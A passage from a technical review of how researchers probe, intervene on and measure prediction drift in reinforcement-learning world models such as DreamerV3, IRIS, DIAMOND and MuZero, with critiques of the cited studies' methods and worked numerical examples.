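Aadithiyan's main test checks whether the probe reads something other than the current divergence. It pools ordinary states with states from noisy observations and sorts them into ten bins by divergence. Within each bin, it compares the 30% with the lowest reconstruction error to the 30% with the highest. The two groups have almost the same average divergence (22.9 and 23.9 nats), but their reconstruction errors differ by a factor of nine.

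On cartpole, the probe separated high-error from low-error states with an AUROC of 0.72. This is the probability that a random high-error state scores higher than a random low-error one, so 0.5 is chance. The standard alternative, disagreement among an ensemble of five separately trained models, reached 0.55. The abstract describes the ensemble as below chance, but this score is slightly above it. At detecting unfamiliar inputs, the ensemble scored 0.97 and the probe 0.49, so the probe is not simply a novelty detector.

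The test has a weakness, however. It sorts states by reconstruction error, not by the count, so it says something about the count only if the two go together among states with equal divergence. On cartpole they do. On the other tasks they don't:

| | Cartpole | Reacher | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the probe's score explained by the count ($R^2$) | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| AUROC at matched divergence (average over runs) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
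| Correlation of reconstruction error with the count, at matched divergence | +0.39 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Gain in recall over a reconstruction-error rule | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.30 |
| Gain in recall over a rule based on the last step's divergence | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

Only cartpole gives a clear result. On the pendulum, the count fits best, but the test result is reversed, with an AUROC below 0.5. Aadithiyan attributes this to the negative correlation in the third row, but reacher also has a negative correlation and its AUROC is above 0.5. Sorting the pendulum states by the count itself gave an AUROC of only 0.53, because states with equal divergence have nearly the same counts.

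The last two rows concern a practical use, a rule that decides at each step whether to check a real observation or rely on the model's imagination. The rule may check 30% of steps, and its recall is the share of the most surprising quarter of steps that it checks. On cartpole and the pendulum, a rule that uses only the previous step's divergence does about as well as the probe or slightly better. The probe does better on reacher, where the count explains the probe's score worst, so its advantage there probably comes from something other than the count.

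### What the edits changed

To test whether the network uses the probe's direction, Aadithiyan removed it from the state. If $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

$$h'_t = h_t - (h_t\cdot v)\,v$$

This lowered the probe's score by 0.586 on average. Fifty random directions barely changed it, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Aadithiyan also ran an interchange intervention on this one coordinate, replacing each state's $h\cdot v$ with the value from a real state that was otherwise similar but had the opposite level of confusion. The score fell by 0.761.

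The probe's score depends on the state only through $h\cdot v$, so removing that component must change the score, and swapping it must give the recipient the donor's score. Editing a random direction must change the score much less, because in a 256-dimensional space a random direction overlaps with $v$ by only about 1/16. Both immediate results would occur even if nothing else in the network depended on $v$, so neither is evidence that the network uses this direction.

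The paper also reports a change in behaviour. Removing the direction reversed 82% of decisions about whether to check reality, compared with 25% for random directions. But a rule that Aadithiyan added to the model makes these decisions by comparing the same probe score with a threshold. The experiments don't measure the actor's actions.

The later effects are more informative, because the edit can reach the probe again only if the network carries it forward. Here they are as fractions of the immediate effect, next to the count's prediction:

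| Steps after the edit | Direction removed | Real value swapped in | Predicted, $0.95^k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The effect of removing the direction shrinks by 19% in the first step, instead of the predicted 5%, and then by about 5% per step on average. The effect of the swap stays closer to the prediction at first but has faded too little by step 10. So the count predicts the timescale roughly, but not the exact curve for either edit.

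The random directions are a weak control for this persistence because they barely moved the score, which left little effect to persist. A better comparison would use directions for other slowly changing quantities, each read with its own probe. The effect could fade because the transition model loses the information or because it moves the information to directions that the probe doesn't read. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed obstacle probe to imagined states in a driving simulator, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 steps without any edit. The paper attributes the drop to the transition model losing the information, but either cause could explain it.

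If the network used its record of surprises to make predictions, removing the direction should change those predictions. In five separately trained models, the removal never changed next-step prediction error more clearly than random edits did. In the main model, it also had no distinguishable effect on how far imagined rollouts drifted from reality. Yet the probe's score correlates with that drift (0.39) and with overestimated reward in imagination (0.48). Aadithiyan concludes that the direction indicates when the dynamics are unreliable but doesn't cause the unreliability.

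Average error can miss the effect of an edit, because an edit can change many predictions without making them better or worse overall. Comparing the edited and unedited predictions directly would show whether they changed.

There is another reason for caution about the null result. The best direction for reading a variable can differ from the direction in which the variable moves the state. Suppose a state contains $h_1=c+n$ and $h_2=n$, where $c$ is the variable and $n$ is a large, unrelated fluctuation. A probe can read $c$ along $(1,-1)$, but changing $c$ moves the state along $(1,0)$. Removing the probe's direction gives

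$$(c+n,\;n)\;\to\;(n+\tfrac{c}{2},\;n+\tfrac{c}{2})$$

The probe now reads zero, although the first number still contains half of $c$. The same may well be true of DreamerV3. In the example, the probe's direction is perpendicular to $(1,1)$, the direction with the most variation. Aadithiyan's direction is 88 degrees from the space spanned by the 50 directions of greatest variation in $h_t$, while a random direction would be about 64 degrees from it.

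The remaining evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the model causally uses the signal. On cartpole, a linear probe can read a signal closely related to recent surprise, and the network preserves a change in that signal for at least ten steps. There is no evidence yet that the network's predictions or the actor's choices depend on the signal.

### Ball and paddle positions in Atari models

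Zhang studied variables that are easier to name, such as the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout and Pong, using the world models IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates each frame by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in several passes.

Linear probes on 10,000 frames per game recovered the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an $R^2$ of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND. In Pong, both models reached at least 0.95. Probes on raw pixels or on an untrained model failed completely for the ball. But a linear probe can read Breakout's paddle position and score almost perfectly from raw pixels, so the world models' near-perfect results for those two variables are little evidence of what the models learned.

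Even the ball's position may have little to do with prediction, since a probe on IRIS's tokenizer, which encodes one image at a time, already gives an $R^2$ of 0.83, and the ten transformer layers add only 0.02. Zhang did not probe velocity, which a model needs to predict where the ball goes next. In DIAMOND, linear probes work best in the narrow middle of the network. In one later layer, a linear probe does worse than guessing the average ($R^2$ of −0.27) while a small neural network reaches 0.91, so a linear alignment map would miss the variable there.

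Zhang intervened by shifting the hidden states in the sixth of IRIS's ten transformer layers along the probes' directions, then measured the KL divergence between the original and new predictions for the next token. Larger shifts produced larger divergences, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball and the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations.

That correlation doesn't distinguish a meaningful direction from any other direction that affects the output. For small shifts, KL divergence generally grows with the square of the shift, and evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. The measure also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved in the right direction, or at all. A test of causal abstraction would decode the predicted frame, check the ball's new position, and compare the result with those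 from random directions. The effects were also small, with the largest shift producing a divergence of 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball.

Replacing whole tokens had much larger effects. Zhang replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn with zeros, an average or a random entry from the vocabulary, and the tokens ranked similarly in importance under all three methods. In Breakout, the most important token covered part of the score and bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. This method locates information the model needs but doesn't isolate a variable, because one token can encode several things.

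Zhang measured all these effects on the immediate predictions and did not follow any of them over several predicted frames.

### Where an edit can last without a recurrent state

In a model with a context window, an edit lasts only if it changes something the model will use again. IRIS keeps its history as tokens, and a program running it may also cache the transformer's intermediate results for each token for later predictions. If the experimenter shifts a hidden state and the program caches the shifted results, the edit can affect later predictions through attention. If the program recomputes everything from the tokens, the edit lasts only if it changed which tokens the model generated.

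That would seldom happen for Zhang's ball edits. A divergence of 0.002 nats means that at most about 3% of the tokens would differ if the random draws were matched as closely as possible. An experimenter who wants to follow such an edit therefore has to specify what the program stores.

DIAMOND takes only the latest four frames as input. An edited frame soon leaves this window, so any later effect of the edit must have passed through the frames generated in the meantime.

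*RolloutFaith* tested these routes directly. Each model predicted four frames by itself, then received one edit while predicting the next. The edit replaced internal values with the ones the model would have computed from the real observation. One step later, the researchers reset either the newest output or the older memory to its unedited value and let the model continue. The table gives the average improvement over steps 9 to 24 on cartpole, in percentage points of overlap between the predicted and the real cart and pole:

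| Model | Nothing reset | Newest frame or latent reset | Older memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.9 | −1.2 | 12.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| STORM | 5.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The older memory is the three preceding frames in DIAMOND, $h_t$ in DreamerV3, and the transformer's stored history in STORM. In DreamerV3, the edit enters through the stochastic part of the state, but within one step nearly all of its lasting effect is in the deterministic part. In DIAMOND, the lasting effect is in the newest frame. In STORM, it is split between the newest latent and the history, so swapping only one of them would make the two conflict.

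Resetting one part also creates a mixed state that the model might never produce, which could by itself reduce the improvement. For DreamerV3 and STORM on cartpole, resets after random edits of the same size had much smaller effects, so the mixed state alone doesn't explain their results, but DIAMOND had no such control.

These edits repair a whole predicted scene rather than set a named variable, so they show where to intervene but don't test a high-level model. They also require the real observation. *RolloutFaith* tried ten methods that estimate the edit without it, including Liu and Chen's low-rank regression. On DreamerV3's cartpole, the regression improved the next eight predictions by 1.1 points on average, but in the other eight combinations of model and task the improvement was at most 0.4 points. Each task had only 15 to 36 training examples, so more data might help.

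They also trained one method on the four frames after the edit instead of on the edited frame. For DIAMOND on cartpole, this raised the gain over eight steps from 0.3 to 3.2 points. On the platform game CoinRun, the same change turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 1.2. Training an edit on later frames can therefore help it last, but not reliably.

### Replaying edits and measuring actions

Each of these studies built its own tools for editing one kind of model. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey et al., 2026) introduces WorldModelLens, an open-source library meant to replace those tools. Once a model has functions to encode an observation, advance the state, create an initial state and sample a latent, the library can record its activations by name and timestep, and overwrite a chosen activation at a chosen step.

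It has two ways to run a model forward. One starts an imagined rollout from a chosen state and, if the model has an actor, lets the actor choose the actions. The other replays a recorded trajectory with an edit in place. Using both, an experimenter could separate an edit's effect on the world model from its effect on the policy.

The library includes adapters for Dreamer, PlaNet, IRIS and several other models, but Challagundla and colleagues demonstrate it only on I-JEPA, which predicts representations of missing parts of an image and has no actions, rewards or policy. They checked whether the image patches that receive the most attention also matter most to the prediction, according to a gradient-based measure, and found weak agreement in all four layers they tested. This shows that the recording system works on one model, but it doesn't test edits in imagined rollouts. The study of full-scale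 Dreamer is still in progress, and some adapters contain reimplementations instead of the published models.

The library scores an edit by how much of the difference between two runs the edit restores, and by default clips this score to between 0 and 1. In rollout experiments, an edit that makes the prediction worse would therefore get the same score as one that does nothing, so experimenters should also keep the unclipped score.

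As of late 2026, no interchange study on a full Dreamer agent appears to have measured the policy's choice of actions. *RolloutFaith* fixed the actions in advance. The closest work, *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (2025), extracts small subnetworks that preserve the agent's task performance. This measures behaviour, but finding a sufficient subnetwork doesn't show which variable it computes or what the agent would do if that variable had another value.

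Cartpole would be a good place to start. With the pole near upright, an experimenter could take a base state where it leans left and a source state where it leans right, then swap only the part of the state aligned with the angle. A high-level model of balancing predicts that the actor will push the cart the other way, and a model of the physics predicts where the pole will go if the actions stay fixed. Measuring both would show whether the actor and the dynamics network use the same variable. The swap would have to include both $h_t$ and $z_t$, since the actor takes both as input and either could still contain the old angle.

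## Measuring how unrolled predictions drift from the world

Interventions can show how a world model produces its predictions, but not how accurate they are. To measure accuracy, a researcher encodes a real observation as a starting state and runs the model for $k$ steps on a recorded sequence of actions, which gives an imagined state $\hat z_k$. The encoder then computes a state $z_k$ from the real observations up to step $k$ under the same actions. In a perfect model, the two states would be equal.

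This comparison has the same form as the closure condition, with the environment replacing the network and the encoder replacing the alignment map, but it measures model error rather than abstraction error.

### What each comparison captures

The distance between the two states is easy to compute but hard to interpret. The scale of the states differs between models, so a distance of 0.5 in one model may be a larger error than a distance of 5 in another. The error would even be zero for an encoder that gives every observation the same state.

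Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, observed this kind of collapse in a task where a robot moves a cube. When they trained a model to match its own encoded future states, its prediction error fell almost to zero, but it never completed the task. A version trained to predict how close each future was to the goal succeeded 79.2% of the time.

Distance also doesn't reflect which errors matter for the task. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that an object's position can be easy to decode and still contribute little to the distance between states. Conversely, over 16-step rollouts in another robot task, Hu and Xu's value-trained model had larger state errors than the state-trained one but usually predicted the value more accurately.

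Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, solve the problem of scale by dividing the squared error by the variation among the encoded states. Over many episodes $e$, their latent rollout consistency is

$$\text{LRC}(k) = 1-\frac{\sum_e \|z_{e,k}-\hat z_{e,k}\|^2}{\sum_e \|z_{e,k}-\bar z_k\|^2}$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average encoded state at step $k$. A score of 1 (or 100%) means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than always predicting the average. The score can still be high for a state that omits most of the scene, so they also check whether the physical quantities are decodable.

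Decoding both the imagined and the encoded state gives errors in physical units, but a decoder trained on encoded observations may fail on imagined states that look unlike them, and it adds errors of its own. To isolate the predictor's error, Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, apply the same frozen decoder to the state encoded from the real next observation and to the predicted state, then subtract the first error from the second. In a cube-moving task, the predictor added only 0.3% of the total error, so the total was almost useless for judging the predictor.

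Decoded images are easy to inspect, but average pixel error gives little weight to a small object such as a ball. Predicted rewards can be compared directly with the environment's, but rewards may be zero for many consecutive steps. Values are more closely related to the agent's choices, but two very different futures can have the same value. Comparing the value network's outputs for the imagined and encoded states also tests only whether they agree, and both may be wrong.

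### MuZero away from its usual actions

MuZero's hidden states don't have to resemble the real scene, so He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, compared rewards. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the difference between the actual rewards $r$ and the predicted rewards $\hat r$:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

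To evaluate a policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences the policy would choose, then took the absolute value. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The longest horizons they tested were 10, 10 and 5 steps, the same as in training. Even for the policy that had collected the training data, the error grew with the horizon, from close to zero at short horizons.

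He et al. tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely a sequence was under the agent's policy, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. These errors limit planning, because search improves a policy only by finding good actions that the policy would otherwise have missed.

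He and colleagues then tested planning directly. They removed the policy network's guidance from the search and replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model. The search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the guidance, the search improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The improvements were much smaller than those from a search that used the real environment's rules.

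This is a harder test than normal play. The search could run up to 16, 128 and 32 steps ahead in the three games, well beyond the training horizons, and random rollouts contain many of the unlikely actions for which the model's predictions are worst. MuZero's ordinary search, which uses the value network, did beat the policy network in all three games.

The policy network seems to help partly by keeping the search where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found smaller errors along the paths of a guided search than along those of an unguided one.

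### How averaging can rescue a search

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied why MuZero plays well despite these errors. They trained it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder that turns hidden states into images or board positions. The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength. But its training loss also shaped the hidden states, so those of an ordinary MuZero may retain less information about the image or board.

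The models learned from five-step rollouts. In the board games, decoded positions were accurate for a few steps and blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, decoded images roughly matched the real game for five steps, but not when the model ran from the start of the game. Errors were worst for small moving objects. In Breakout, however, the decoder missed the ball even without any unrolling, so a ball missing from a later image doesn't necessarily mean the dynamics failed.

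Predicted values sometimes stayed accurate for longer than predicted images. MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, where the imagined positions no longer make sense. In Gomoku, the predicted value still matched the game's result for about ten steps after the end.

The proposed explanation for MuZero's success is that the search averages many values. If action $i$ has true value $\mu_i$ and the search evaluates it $n_i$ times with errors $\delta_{i,j}$, its average is

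$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,j}$$

Individual errors may grow with depth, but their average can shrink towards zero if the predictions are too high as often as they are too low. Guei and colleagues tested this by averaging predicted values over 1, 15 or 30 steps. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps reduced the error considerably. In Pong it made no difference, which suggests that the errors there were mostly in the same direction.

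Averaging can't remove a consistent bias. Suppose two actions have true values of 0.6 and 0.5. If the model overestimates both by 0.2, their order doesn't change, but if it overestimates only the second, that action appears to be worth 0.7 and ranks first. More simulations with the same bias won't correct the mistake. The averaging test also followed recorded games, whereas a search explores many moves that nobody played. Results from He et al. suggest that the errors on those moves are larger.

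More simulations made MuZero stronger in Go and Gomoku and had no effect in Pong, where it already played almost perfectly. The correction stopped working in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where performance declined once the search used thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues think accumulated value errors may be the cause.

### Strong agents with weak world models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, found a similar gap in agents that use a world model mainly for training. They reproduced five such agents, including Simulus, which predicts images as sequences of tokens. They then froze each agent's final world model and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it. Pong scores range from −21 to 21:

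| Agent | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policy did worse than the original agent in 23 of 26 Atari games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Testing DIAMOND on all 26 games would have taken too much compute.

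The imagined games looked consistent when the original agents played them. When an independently trained controller played them, balls and paddles disappeared, and the ball changed direction without touching anything. Recurrent, transformer and diffusion models therefore make errors similar to MuZero's on unfamiliar actions. However, the scores don't show at which step the predictions fail, and a policy trained in a frozen model may also learn to exploit the model's errors.

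Lu and colleagues suggest that the world model only has to generate useful practice close to what the agent already does, while new real data keeps correcting the model. To test this, they froze the world model halfway through the normal training budget and kept training the rest of the agent. DreamerV3's final score fell from 1.0 to −19.0 and STORM's from 20.4 to −7.2, but Simulus improved from 14.8 to 20.5. Each agent had only one training run, so these results only partly support the explanation.

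### Drift over 10 and 30 steps

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured drift step by step in three kinds of model. Besides DreamerV3, they tested TD-MPC2, which learns a latent model for planning from rewards and values, and LeWM, which learns only to predict the encoding of the next observation. Models of LeWM's type are known as joint-embedding models. For DreamerV3, they averaged 500 random rollouts from each starting state. These are the LRC scores on cartpole, where the task is to swing a pole upright:

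| Model | Given physical state, 10 steps | Given physical state, 30 steps | Given images, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

Working from images, LeWM predicted best but earned a reward of only 151 out of a possible 1,000 or so, while TD-MPC2 solved the same task despite its low prediction score. In a larger TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and 30-step LRC were uncorrelated (−0.11). On several walking tasks, that model earned nearly perfect reward with an LRC close to zero.

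Much of the drift may begin in the starting state, since a single image does not show velocity. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained TD-MPC2 with the true velocities added to its images, its 10-step score rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, even though it received no velocities during the rollout. The same change lowered DreamerV3's score to 37.9%.

The scores were usually the same or lower on each agent's own trajectories. LRC depends on how much the states vary, and an agent that keeps a pole upright visits a narrow range of states, so even a small error can produce a low score. The lower scores therefore may not conflict with the finding that MuZero predicts familiar actions best.

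Error grows at different rates, and sometimes doesn't grow at all. *SmallWorlds* (2025) reports exponential error growth in MoSim, which predicts each state from the previous one alone, but much less growth in three other models. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest. Under the error recursion, error can shrink when the dynamics bring different states together.

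Making the first predicted step more accurate doesn't reliably improve planning either. When Cheung and He continued training LeWM on a block-pushing task, the first epoch improved both its one-step accuracy and its planning. Across the 15 checkpoints from then on, one-step error kept falling but had almost no correlation with planning success (−0.010). In a navigation task, error fell by 93% while success stayed roughly the same. Their planning tests couldn't reliably detect changes smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so there may still be a small benefit.

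### When a late step can affect a choice

TD-MPC2 can act well despite severe drift. It plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned value for everything after that, so the model's errors at step 30 don't affect the plan. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the learned reward, value and policy networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone. The models trained on physical states still scored about 900 on pendulum and cartpole when the planning horizon was long enough, but those trained on images reached only about 550 and 400.

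Other planners depend on the late steps of a rollout. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied planners for a simulated robot arm that choose the actions whose imagined states come closest to a target. With a five-step rollout, the success rate fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps away, even when the planner used a perfect simulator. With the learned model, a short rollout and no replanning, the planner reached distant targets 23% of the time. Replanning raised this to 30%, and extending the rollout as far as the target raised it to 47%, despite the accumulated errors.

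In a MuZero search, the influence of a late state depends on how many other evaluations are averaged with its value. Suppose 25 simulations pass through an action, and an edit changes the value of a single state 15 steps later by 0.5. The action's average value changes by about 0.02, which can change the move only if two actions are nearly tied or the edit redirects later simulations.

In Dreamer, a reward 15 steps later has a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^{15}$ in the learning target, or about 0.44 if $\lambda=0.95$ and the episode is certain to continue. Late rewards therefore have a considerable effect, but only through training. To see how they affect behaviour, an experimenter would have to repeat an edit over many training updates and compare the resulting policies.

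A probe's reading at step 15 of an imagined rollout can predict the agent's next action perfectly even if the agent ignores that step, because the starting state influences both the reading and the action. To test whether the agent uses step 15, the experimenter has to change the state at that step, leave the earlier steps alone, and check whether the action changes.

Drift complicates this experiment because an alignment map fitted to encoded observations may not work on late imagined states, for the same reason that a decoder may fail on them. If an edit at step 15 has no effect on the action, the agent may ignore that step, or the map may have led the experimenter to edit the wrong part of the state. To tell these two cases apart, the experimenter can first check that the edit changes the model's later predictions as intended, and then measure the action.

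## Experiments that perturb whole trajectories

If either of two prediction errors is enough to make an agent fail, the agent will still fail when only one is corrected. An experimenter who tests each step separately will then find no cause. Several recent designs avoid this problem by changing many steps in the same run and learning from the results which steps matter.

### One cause for a whole episode

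Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for a single quantity that explains why a trained policy gets more reward in some episodes than in others. They add a small random shift $\delta_t$ to the policy's actions before they take effect in the environment, and record all the states, actions and rewards.

The high-level model has only two variables, a cause $Z$ and the total reward $Y$, with $Y=\alpha Z+\text{noise}$. One learned map, $\tau$, computes $Z$ from every state and action in the episode. Another, $\omega$, converts the whole list of shifts into a single shift of $Z$. The shifts can't act on $Y$ directly, so the model can represent their effect on reward only through $Z$.

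Suppose the moving object's policy chooses an acceleration before each of the five steps, and $Y$ is the final position. A shift in the first acceleration moves the object further at all five steps, and a shift in the last does so only once, so the correct map is

$$\omega(\delta) = 5\delta_0+4\delta_1+3\delta_2+2\delta_3+\delta_4$$

The weights show which times matter most, and nobody had to guess them beforehand.

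To learn the maps for a real policy, Kekić and colleagues run 100 episodes with each set of shifts and minimise

$$\mathbb E_{\delta}\Big[D\big(P^{\delta}(\tau(X),Y)\,\big\|\,P_{\mathcal H}^{\omega(\delta)}(Z,Y)\big)\Big]+\eta\,\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[W(\tau(X))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the episode's states and actions, $P^\delta$ is the distribution in the shifted episodes, and $P_{\mathcal H}$ is the high-level model's prediction. The first term turns the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues into a training objective, where $D$ is a KL divergence that compares only means and variances. A flexible $\tau$ could match these even if the distribution of $Z$ were far from Gaussian, so the second term, with weight $\eta$, penalises the distance between the distribution of $\tau(X)$ and a Gaussian.

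For the trained policies, $\tau$ is a sum of separate curves, one for each variable at each timestep. This makes $\tau$ easy to plot, but it can't represent interactions between variables, such as a push that helps when a pendulum swings right and hurts when it swings left.

Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact solution is unique, apart from the scale and zero point of $Z$. The proof assumes that independent noise with a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian, is added to the variables, that $Z$ affects $Y$, and that the solution is exact for every possible shift of every state and action. The reinforcement learning experiments shift only actions, so the theorem does not guarantee that the explanations found in them are unique. They also conjecture that infinitely many maps can fit equally well if the shifts leave part of their range untested.

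### Biases in pendulum and table tennis policies

In ten random models built to satisfy the assumptions, the method found the correct maps. Kekić and colleagues also tested it on a pendulum that a policy has to swing upright. They shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and used the reward from the remaining steps as $Y$. They collected 10 million episodes for each of two policies.

One policy did better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise, although the task is symmetric. According to $\omega$, more negative torque would raise the other policy's reward. This policy often let the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drove it through a full turn to recover.

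The first finding comes from the random starting positions, which the experiment did not shift, and the second comes from the shifts in torque. The comparison between starting positions is still fair because they are random, but a simple table of rewards by starting side would also have shown the bias. An earlier version of the method, which used linear maps, found the second problem but missed the first.

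The other test used a simulated robot arm that returns table tennis balls. The arm received more reward when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and less when it swung forward too early. Balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net were harder to return, and the positions of 400 missed balls supported this. The robot can't affect the ball before hitting it, so the finding about difficult balls again comes from random variation between launches.

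### Learning a model that runs forward

The learned cause $Z$ is the extreme case of block alignment, where the whole episode is one block. $Z$ has no value until the episode ends, and no rule updates it from step to step. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) instead learn a high-level model that runs forward in time.

Dyer and colleagues start from a detailed epidemic simulator, a grid of people who are each susceptible, infected or recovered and can infect their neighbours. They replace it with a surrogate that needs less computation and predicts only how many people are in each group. They fix $\tau$, which counts the people in each group, and learn both the surrogate and the map $\omega$, which translates the simulator's infection and recovery rates into the surrogate's. They minimise the KL divergence between the simulator's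 counts and the surrogate's, averaged over a chosen distribution of interventions. A low average limits how common large errors can be. If it is 0.01, at most 10% of interventions from the same distribution can have a divergence of 0.1 or more.

The intervention of interest is a lockdown, which sets the infection probability to zero for a few steps in the middle of a run. Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate once on runs with constant rates and once on a mixture that also included lockdowns. They call the first version "observational" but admit that this is a misnomer, because even those runs set the rates and the initial infections. The table divides the squared error after training with lockdowns by the error after training without them:

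| Surrogate | Tests that include lockdowns | Tests without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.07 | 1.40 |
| Epidemic equations and recurrent network | 0.18 | 1.42 |
| Epidemic equations alone | 0.36 | 4.22 |

Training with lockdowns greatly improved predictions about lockdowns but made predictions for runs without them somewhat worse. The equations alone worsened the most, probably because they have no trainable parameters of their own and a single $\omega$ had to fit both kinds of run. In one example, a surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.

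The lesson for world models is to fit the high-level update $G$ to edited rollouts as well as ordinary ones. But the test lockdowns had the same length and range of starting times as the training lockdowns, so the results don't show that a surrogate can predict the effects of a new kind of intervention.

The surrogates also don't show how the simulator stores the epidemic. The three counts don't contain all the information needed to predict the next counts, since ten infected people in a cluster have fewer susceptible neighbours than ten scattered across the grid. A recurrent surrogate can use its hidden state to make up for the missing information, but nobody has matched that state to anything in the simulator.

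### Shapley shares of a shortfall

A policy trained in a world model often does worse in the real environment. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, divide this shortfall among the timesteps of one recorded real episode. They rerun the episode many times, each time with the world model generating the transitions at a different set of steps.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, is a way to divide a total among contributors who may affect one another. Let $V(S)$ be the amount of the shortfall that disappears when the world model generates the steps in the set $S$. In an episode of $N$ steps, the share of step $t$ is

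$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \not\ni t}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{t\})-V(S)\big]$$

Step $t$'s share of the shortfall is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which one could switch the steps to the world model. The shares sum to the total shortfall.

Suppose a two-step episode earns 2 points in reality and 10 in the world model:

| Steps generated by the world model | Return | Shortfall removed |
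|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Step 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 10 | 8 |

If step 1 switches first, it adds 4 points and step 2 adds the other 4. If step 2 switches first, it adds 1 point and step 1 adds 7. Averaging over the two orders gives step 1 a share of $(4+7)/2=5.5$ and step 2 a share of $(4+1)/2=2.5$. Testing each step separately would account for only 5 of the 8 points.

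Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure the missing part as an interaction, which here is $8-4-1+0=3$. They study a robot policy that receives camera images, the robot's own position and a written instruction. They replace one or more of these inputs during chosen phases of a task, rerun the whole task in a simulator, and calculate a Shapley share for each input in each phase. In 25 of 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases.

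Some pairs of inputs had a negative interaction, where the later input mattered more when the earlier one was missing. For these pairs, replacing the earlier input made the later one's contribution about 3.3 times as large. The increase follows from the definition, but its size shows how much an input's importance can depend on what happened earlier. Kim and Park also found that a robot could still complete its task after an early disturbance without returning to its original path, so a normal outcome doesn't mean that an edit's effect has faded.

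The two-step example leaves out a complication in the calculation by Li and colleagues. The recording contains real transitions only for states the agent visited, so once a rerun leaves the recorded path, the world model has to generate all the remaining steps too. If switching step 1 leads to a new state, step 2 switches automatically and the return is 10 instead of 6. The shares then become 7.5 and 0.5. An early step can therefore get credit for removing errors that happen later.

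### Finding planted errors

An episode of $N$ steps has $2^N$ sets of steps to try. Li and colleagues reduce the work by first treating each half of the episode as a single contributor. They discard a half if it contributes almost nothing, divide what remains again, and continue down to single steps. On 300 steps of Pong, this took 34 reruns, while a method that treated every step separately from the start took 4,200 on average.

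The search assumes that few steps matter and that their effects have the same sign. If one error lowers the agent's score by 3 points and another in the same block raises it by 3, the block can appear irrelevant and the search may discard both errors.

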